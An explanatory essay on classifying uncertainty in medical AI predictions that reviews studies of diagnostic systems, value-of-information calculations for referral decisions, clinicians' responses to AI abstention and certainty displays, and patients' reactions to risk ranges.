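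Microsoft researchers published a study of MAI-DxO in *Science* in October 2026. *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor*, a Reuters story carried by KSL, reports that the system was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on over 300 unusual cases, although the physicians could use textbooks and the internet. Its tests also cost less. *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark*, from EconoTimes, reports 83% accuracy on the complex cases and 80% on a separate set from emergency departments. It adds that the simulation did not establish how patients would fare. The researchers next plan to test the system on patients in the emergency waiting room of a Boston hospital.

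MAI-DxO is good evidence that software can choose well what to find out next. SDBench rewards it for those choices, not for labelling its uncertainty. But the benchmark measures whether the diagnosis is correct rather than whether it leads to a better decision, so a costly test that distinguishes two diseases with the same treatment can raise the accuracy score without changing the patient's care.

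Research on uncertainty estimates has been slower to change. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) criticizes the fact that most of it still concerns single questions and answers. The paper lists several unsolved problems for software agents, including how to model uncertainty that changes during an interaction.

### Whose values?

The gain of 9 units and the loss of 1 are assumptions, and different values would change the results. Bickford Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the right loss function can be hard to know in practice. For prostate biopsies, Vickers and colleagues treat any threshold from 5% to 25% as reasonable.

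Suppose the three women's thresholds cover the same range, and keep the loss from a needless referral at 1 unit. If Beth's threshold is 5%, her blood test is worth 0.3 units. If it is 25%, the test is worth nothing, because she would not go even with a result of 22%. Resolving Carol's uncertainty is worth nothing if her threshold is 10%, but about 0.13 units if it is 20%. So nobody can tell from the models alone whether an uncertainty matters.

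The dependence on values also has an advantage, because it puts a woman's medical and personal uncertainties on a common scale, which Han, Klein and Arora's scheme lacked. Suppose the van driver thinks it equally likely that a needless operation would do her 1 unit of harm or, if it led to her losing her job, 3 units. The average harm is 2 units, so at a risk of 12% she would rather wait. A blood test like Beth's would be worth 0.21 units to her. A call to the surgical centre, which might take five minutes, would be worth 0.10 units if it settled the question about her job.

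Those figures are only as reliable as the 1 and the 3, which she would have to make up. The scale may also leave out some of what she cares about. Carol might want to know whether her risk is 15% or 25% so that she can prepare her family, even though she will accept the referral either way. The calculation gives this no value unless someone adds it to the loss function. Sadatsafavi and colleagues also note that patients and doctors are on average risk averse, so they may turn down the option with the highest expected benefit to avoid a chance of serious harm. Adjusting the formulas for this requires estimating how risk averse each patient is.

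### When the value itself is wrong

Calculating the value of information requires predicting what it will show. Bickford Smith and colleagues explain that this usually means using the current model to simulate uncollected data and approximating how the model would change in response. Both steps can introduce errors, which are likely to grow with the amount of new data.

An ensemble that underestimates epistemic uncertainty will often underestimate the value of resolving it. The van driver's ensemble implied that finding out which model is right would be worth only 0.04 units. But nobody has tested the models at her hospital. If the true rate there for women like her could equally well be 2% or 22%, a local evaluation would be worth 0.4 units, ten times as much.

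Sadatsafavi and colleagues' method has similar limits. It assumes that the model's structure is correct and does not account for systematic differences between the patients used to develop the model and those it will be applied to. They advise caution with machine learning models, because their many adjustable parameters can make a wrong structure harmful.

Estimates for new tests can also be too optimistic. Beth's groups at 2% and 22% might come from a study at a leading hospital. If the test separates women at her own hospital less well, into groups at 9% and 15%, its value falls from 0.4 units to 0.05. If its drawbacks add up to 0.1 units, a gynaecologist relying on the study's figures would wrongly order it.

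Vickers and colleagues say that value of information analysis is relatively complex and that researchers have not used it widely for prediction models. But a gynaecologist can apply a rough version without any units. Before ordering a test, she can ask what she would recommend after a good result and after a bad one. If the answer is the same, the test cannot help with this decision. She still needs some idea of how much a result could change her estimate of the risk, which she may not have for a new test.

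### Where the source still helps

A gynaecologist can use value of information to compare tests and enquiries she has already thought of, but not to come up with new ones. Knowing where the uncertainty comes from helps with that. Bickford Smith and colleagues, who would replace the aleatoric–epistemic view, grant that separating sources has "clear utility" when looking for new data. Kirchhof and colleagues think the split remains important for choosing which cases to add to a model's training data.

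Anna's models give different predictions, so her gynaecologist might look for records of more women like her or ask an experienced colleague to read the scan. Beth's models give similar predictions and were trained on records from thousands of women like her, so collecting more would be a waste of effort and her gynaecologist should look for another test. For the van driver, only data from her own hospital would be useful. Young's three-way division distinguishes this need from a need for more data of the same kind.

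Each of these suggestions must then pass the other test, which is whether the answer could arrive in time and move the woman's risk across her threshold. Carol's models give different risks, as Anna's do, so the suggestion is again to search for more records. But both of Carol's possible risks are above 10%, so if that is her threshold, her gynaecologist can skip the search and book the referral.

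## What clinicians and patients do when told the kind of uncertainty

Each way of sorting uncertainty comes with advice, such as letting a model abstain when epistemic uncertainty is high, or skipping enquiries that could not change a referral. The advice helps only if people respond sensibly when told about the uncertainty. In *The Clinician's Veto*, LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026) asked 136 American clinicians with prescribing rights how they would respond to aleatoric and to epistemic uncertainty. Other researchers have measured what clinicians and patients do when they learn that a prediction is uncertain, though mostly without saying which kind of uncertainty.

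### A survey of prescribing clinicians

The survey was about AI agents that would prescribe drugs without a clinician reviewing each decision. Respondents imagined that such an agent had passed a case to them because it had low confidence in its choice. In Scenario A, several drugs were defensible and the evidence did not clearly favour one. In Scenario B, patients like this one were rare in the agent's training data. LaRocco and colleagues meant A to illustrate aleatoric uncertainty and B to illustrate epistemic uncertainty, but respondents never saw those words.

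Of the respondents, 59.8% said the scenarios required fundamentally different approaches, 9.8% saw only minor differences, 22.7% would review both cases the same way, and 7.6% were unsure. Respondents also chose what the agent should show them.

| What the agent should show | Scenario A: several defensible drugs | Scenario B: rare patient |
|---|---|---|
| Competing drugs, with the agent's confidence in each | 71.0% | 36.9% |
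| The patient's clinical data only, with no recommendation | 15.3% | 46.9% |

At least a third of the respondents must have changed their answer between the scenarios, so the reason for a model's uncertainty matters to many clinicians. Their answers make sense, because an agent trained on many similar patients may provide useful information about each drug, even if none is clearly best. If it was trained on hardly any, its confidence figures mean little, and showing them risks automation bias, the tendency to follow a computer's recommendation even when it is wrong.

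Respondents agreed much less about the rare patient. Just under half wanted the model to abstain, as Bakumenko and colleagues advise when epistemic uncertainty is high. More than a third wanted to see the competing drugs, and some wrote that they wanted both.

The survey recorded stated preferences about imaginary cases, so it cannot show that clinicians prescribe better when they get the screen they prefer. LaRocco and colleagues recruited through email lists at several institutions, but most respondents came from a single university-associated hospital system. Few wanted AI agents to prescribe at all, and support for letting them write new prescriptions without a clinician's approval was 5% or less. This reluctance may have made abstention more attractive. Respondents also saw the scenarios together and had to say whether they were "meaningfully different", which may have prompted some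 to look for a difference.

The respondents also knew for certain the source of the agent's uncertainty, whereas real software would have to estimate it. Jiménez and colleagues showed that common methods can misclassify a model's errors as chance. If that happened with a rare patient, her doctor would see the screen that most respondents wanted for Scenario A, a list of drugs with confidence figures, but the figures would be based on almost no data.

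Scenario A is not clearly aleatoric either. The evidence may favour neither drug because large trials have shown that both work equally often, so that which patients recover is a matter of chance. But it may also favour neither because nobody has run a large enough trial, which is a lack of knowledge. The survey therefore contrasts a gap in medical evidence with a gap in one model's training data. Respondents reacted to a plain sentence giving the reason for the uncertainty, and a longer list of sources could supply that reason just as well as the aleatoric–epistemic split.

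LaRocco and colleagues also suggest that when a patient comes to harm, responsibility falls more naturally on the clinician if the uncertainty was aleatoric and on the developer if it was epistemic. They did not test this, since their questions about blame varied the agent's level of confidence but not the reason for it.

### What clinicians do with a model's uncertainty

*On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* (2025) tested how AI abstention affected 259 clinicians diagnosing and treating hospitalised patients. Their accuracy was 66% without AI, 56% when they saw inaccurate AI predictions, and 64% when the AI abstained instead.

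Yang and colleagues' radiotherapy study did not measure how well doctors do when a model abstains. In the abstention experiment, clinicians were about as accurate in those cases as they would have been with no model. The benefit of abstaining over showing an inaccurate prediction may be larger or smaller than eight percentage points, since the 95% intervals for accuracy run from 46% to 66% with inaccurate predictions and from 54% to 73% with abstention. Abstention also seemed to change which mistakes the clinicians made, so care may differ even when accuracy is similar.

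Many systems show their certainty instead of abstaining. In *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists' performance in BI-RADS 4 classification* (2022), Jungmann, Ziegelmayer and colleagues asked four radiologists to classify 200 suspicious breast lesions as benign or malignant. On their own, the radiologists were right 75.0% of the time. Seeing a heatmap of the image areas that most influenced a neural network made almost no difference (75.3%). When they also saw the network's prediction and its certainty, their accuracy rose to 77.8%.

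The network was right for only about 73% of the lesions, slightly worse than the radiologists, but they still gained from using it. Its certainty may have helped them judge when to follow it. All four said the certainty affected their trust, and they reported changing their minds when it reached 70–80% and the heatmap looked plausible. But the prediction and the certainty appeared together, so Jungmann and colleagues could not tell which of them helped. The certainty was also just the network's probability for its own answer, which does not show how much evidence it was based on.

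In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses depended very little on whether the software displayed high or low certainty. Their average confidence was 7.82 when it displayed high certainty and 7.69 when it displayed low certainty. When the software did not display its certainty, the averages were 7.54 for high-certainty cases and 7.47 for low-certainty cases, so displaying it widened the gap by only about 0.06 points.

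Clinicians can also accept a wrong answer despite a warning. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts saw images of blood cells, each with a model's classification and an uncertainty score. They agreed with the model in 12 of 30 responses to wrong classifications. Nobody classified the same images without the score, so it is unclear whether the score prevented any mistakes. The experts then read an explanation of the uncertainty. In four instances, they said it had made them more confident because it matched their own reasons for doubt. Such an explanation could be persuasive even when the prediction is wrong.

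Clinicians say they want to know about uncertainty. In *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, health professionals rated how important it was to know various things about a model. The model's uncertainty received the most "strongly agree" answers, but the differences from other kinds of explanation were not statistically significant.

Harrigan, Morgenshtern and colleagues (2022), in *Considerations for Visualizing Uncertainty in Clinical Machine Learning Models*, showed cardiac critical care clinicians sketches of three ways to display uncertainty. They concluded that trust may depend less on how large the uncertainty is than on how clearly the display shows its sources. This favours classifying uncertainty by source, but it concerns trust rather than accuracy, and a clear account of the sources could make clinicians trust a bad prediction more.

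*Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making* (2023) describes SepsisLab, a system closer to the decision-based approach. It shows how likely a patient is to have or develop sepsis, with an uncertainty range, and recommends further laboratory tests that would narrow the range. The clinicians who evaluated it liked the design, but this is not evidence that they diagnosed sepsis any better. The test that narrows the range most is also not always the one that could change the treatment, as the referral examples showed.

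Conformal prediction can produce a list of possible diagnoses. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that there is no well-defined best way to use such a list, and that nobody has clearly explained how it affects decisions compared with other displays. A doctor who sees "benign or malignant" learns that the model cannot rule out either, but not which is more likely.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review, counted 11 studies out of 57 that found clinicians relied on AI appropriately. Certainty signals were one of several influences on appropriate reliance, along with good explanations and feedback on how well the system performed. Three of the 11 studies also reported problems such as over-reliance. Popat and Ive found that models for detecting dementia and depression performed better when they referred uncertain cases to human experts. But the referrals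 were simulated and no clinician saw an uncertainty estimate, so the result does not show how clinicians would behave.

None of these experiments showed clinicians aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty separately and then measured their decisions. UCSF's registered trial, *Transforming Clinical Decision Support Systems*, addresses part of this gap. Clinicians see AI probabilities with or without 95% intervals, some accurate and some misleading, then revise their own probabilities and rank tests and treatments. The trial could show whether a wide interval leads clinicians to order different tests, but not whether knowing why the interval is wide helps them.

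### Worry and ambiguity aversion

Researchers have more often told members of the public that a medical risk is uncertain than told them what kind of uncertainty it involves. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes focus groups in which Han and others asked 48 American adults to imagine their risk of colon cancer. Most found a range of 5% to 13% more worrying than a single figure of 9%, but some found it less worrying or saw no difference.

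Psychologists call the more common reaction ambiguity aversion, a dislike of risks whose probability is unknown. An example is preferring to bet on the fair coin rather than on the coin whose bias is unknown.

Han, Klein and colleagues (2011), in *Communication of uncertainty regarding individualized cancer risk estimates*, followed up with two online experiments on adults aged 40 and over. In the first, 240 people received a hypothetical risk of colorectal cancer as a single figure or a confidence interval, in words or as a picture. Intervals made people worry more about cancer, especially in text and among less optimistic people. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reports that the range lowered worry when shown as a picture. In the second experiment, 135 people received fuller text and graphics, and the difference between formats disappeared.

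Han, Klein and colleagues did not report effect sizes, so it is hard to know how much extra worry a doctor should expect. Extra worry is not always bad. A woman whose 20% risk could be anything from 6% to 48% has a good reason to want another test, and a little worry might lead her to ask for one. Worry would be harmful if it changed her decision about an operation for no good reason, but the experiments did not measure whether anyone would accept treatment. They measured worry and perceived risk.

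Ambiguity aversion may affect how people see medical care. Han, Williams and colleagues found that people with a stronger aversion were more pessimistic about several cancer screening tests. The researchers regard this as a bias against medical intervention. The finding is a correlation, so it cannot show that giving patients a range would put them off a useful test.

An interval conveys epistemic uncertainty. A few studies have tried to convey the aleatoric kind, for example by drawing 100 people and scattering the 20 who will be affected among them instead of grouping them in a corner. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for people who design decision aids for patients, reports that such displays had no significant effect on perceived risk. In one study, they made people less sure of the estimated risk. This is odd because scattering the figures shows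 that nobody knows who will be affected, not that the estimate of 20 might be wrong.

### Numerical ranges and vague statements

A doctor can express epistemic uncertainty by giving a range or by saying that the figure is uncertain. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) compared these options for news statistics. In the first experiment, 1,122 people read about unemployment, tigers in India or global temperatures. One group saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Another also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third read that there was "some uncertainty" and that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

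The table gives differences, in standard deviations, from the group that saw only the estimate. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one.

| Effect on readers | Numerical range | Vague statement |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seemed | +0.45 | +1.17 |
| Trust in the number | −0.17 (not significant) | −0.75 |
| Trust in the report's writers | +0.02 (not significant) | −0.28 |

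The range made people see that the number was uncertain without reducing their trust much. The vague statement reduced trust considerably more, although its effect on trust in the writers did not recur in a second experiment. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* found a similar pattern in two later studies and advises against replacing a range with a general remark that uncertainty exists. A vague statement also contains less information than a range, so these results don't show that words are always worse than numbers.

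The second experiment by van der Bles and colleagues included ranges half as wide and twice as wide as the original. The width did not significantly affect how uncertain people thought the number was. If patients read ranges the same way, "18 to 22 in 100" and "6 to 48 in 100" might sound equally uncertain to them unless the doctor explains what the width means. However, nobody in these experiments was reading about their own health, and patients may pay closer attention to their own risk than to unemployment figures.

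The results also suggest that telling a patient only the kind of uncertainty could reduce her trust. "The epistemic uncertainty is high" gives her no range, and in plain words it means something like "we don't know enough about this figure", which is close to the vague statement that reduced trust. Adding a reason might help, but the experiments did not test that.

### When a doctor should leave it out

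Riley and colleagues want developers to calculate and publish the uncertainty of every predicted risk, but they do not want doctors to tell patients about it by default. Many people already find a single risk hard to understand, and an interval adds uncertainty about the risk itself. Riley and colleagues also take seriously the concern that telling patients about this uncertainty could increase anxiety and reduce trust. They cite an international group that sets standards for patient decision aids and advises caution for similar reasons.

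The patient groups that were consulted generally wanted to know how uncertain the predictions about them were. One member of a group for Ewing sarcoma, a bone cancer, recalled a consultant giving a patient a 70% chance of survival, and wrote that knowing the uncertainty interval around that figure might have led to different treatment. They accepted that some patients would not want this information or would not change their decision because of it.

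Whether an interval matters can depend on the patient. In an example from Riley and colleagues, a model puts the risk of prostate cancer at 0.5% for each of two men, with the same epistemic uncertainty, an interval from 0.1% to 10%. An 85-year-old with several other illnesses might decide that even a 10% risk does not justify a biopsy, so he has little reason to discuss the uncertainty. A healthy 40-year-old has more reason to discuss it, because he could gain decades from early treatment and might want more information.

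Han and colleagues report that doctors rarely communicate epistemic uncertainty. They criticize researchers for concentrating on how to communicate it and neglecting whether and why to do so. Sometimes a doctor has good reason to play it down. When a patient is dying, a precise estimate may help her consider palliative care but may also cause great distress.

### What a gynaecologist could say

Each way of sorting uncertainty leads to a different conversation between clinician and patient. The table gives one or two sentences for each, using the women with ovarian tumours from the earlier examples.

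| Way of sorting uncertainty | What the gynaecologist could say | Evidence that it helps patients |
|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric or epistemic | "About 20 in 100 women with results like yours have cancer. The true number could be anywhere from 6 to 48, because the model has learned from very few women like you." | Experiments on ranges show mixed effects on worry and little loss of trust. They did not test the explanation. |
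| Longer list of sources | "Nobody has tested this model at our hospital, and your blood result was missing. I'll add the result and run the model again." | None. Clinicians' trust may depend on seeing the sources. |
| What it is about and who has it | "I'm not sure how well this figure applies here. What worries you most about having an operation?" | None. The research so far has mostly described people's uncertainties. |
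| Effect on the decision | To Carol: "Your risk could be 15% or 25%, but I'd refer you either way." To Beth: "A blood test this week could show that you don't need the referral." | None. The case for it comes from decision theory. |

The sentences about the decision seem the most useful, because they tell Carol and Beth what to do next. *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* supports what the gynaecologist says to Carol, noting that even an interval from 30% to 95% may not matter if every risk in it counts as high. But "I'd refer you either way" assumes that Carol's threshold is 10%, so her gynaecologist should first ask how she feels about surgery.

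The aleatoric–epistemic distinction helps Beth least. If her doctor told her only that the uncertainty was due to chance, she could easily conclude that no test would help and decline the test that might spare her an unnecessary referral.

The question about the operation takes very little time, and for the van driver it could bring out the worry about her job.

### The comparison that nobody has run

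No published experiment appears to have given people the same cases and predicted risks, varied only the description of the uncertainty, and measured their decisions. In such an experiment, one group of clinicians would see only the risk, and another would see the risk with an interval. Further groups would also learn whether the uncertainty was mainly aleatoric or epistemic, which source it came from, or which available test could change the decision. Researchers could then compare the tests ordered, the referrals and the accuracy of the diagnoses. In a parallel study, they could ask patients to choose between an operation and waiting, and check whether the choices matched the thresholds the patients had stated beforehand.

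Such an experiment would have to be large. Suppose clinicians are right 64% of the time, as they were when the AI abstained, and knowing the kind of uncertainty raises this to 69%. Researchers would need about 1,400 independent decisions in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. The experiment should also include cases where the software mislabels the uncertainty, because a clinician who trusts a wrong label may do worse than one who sees no label.
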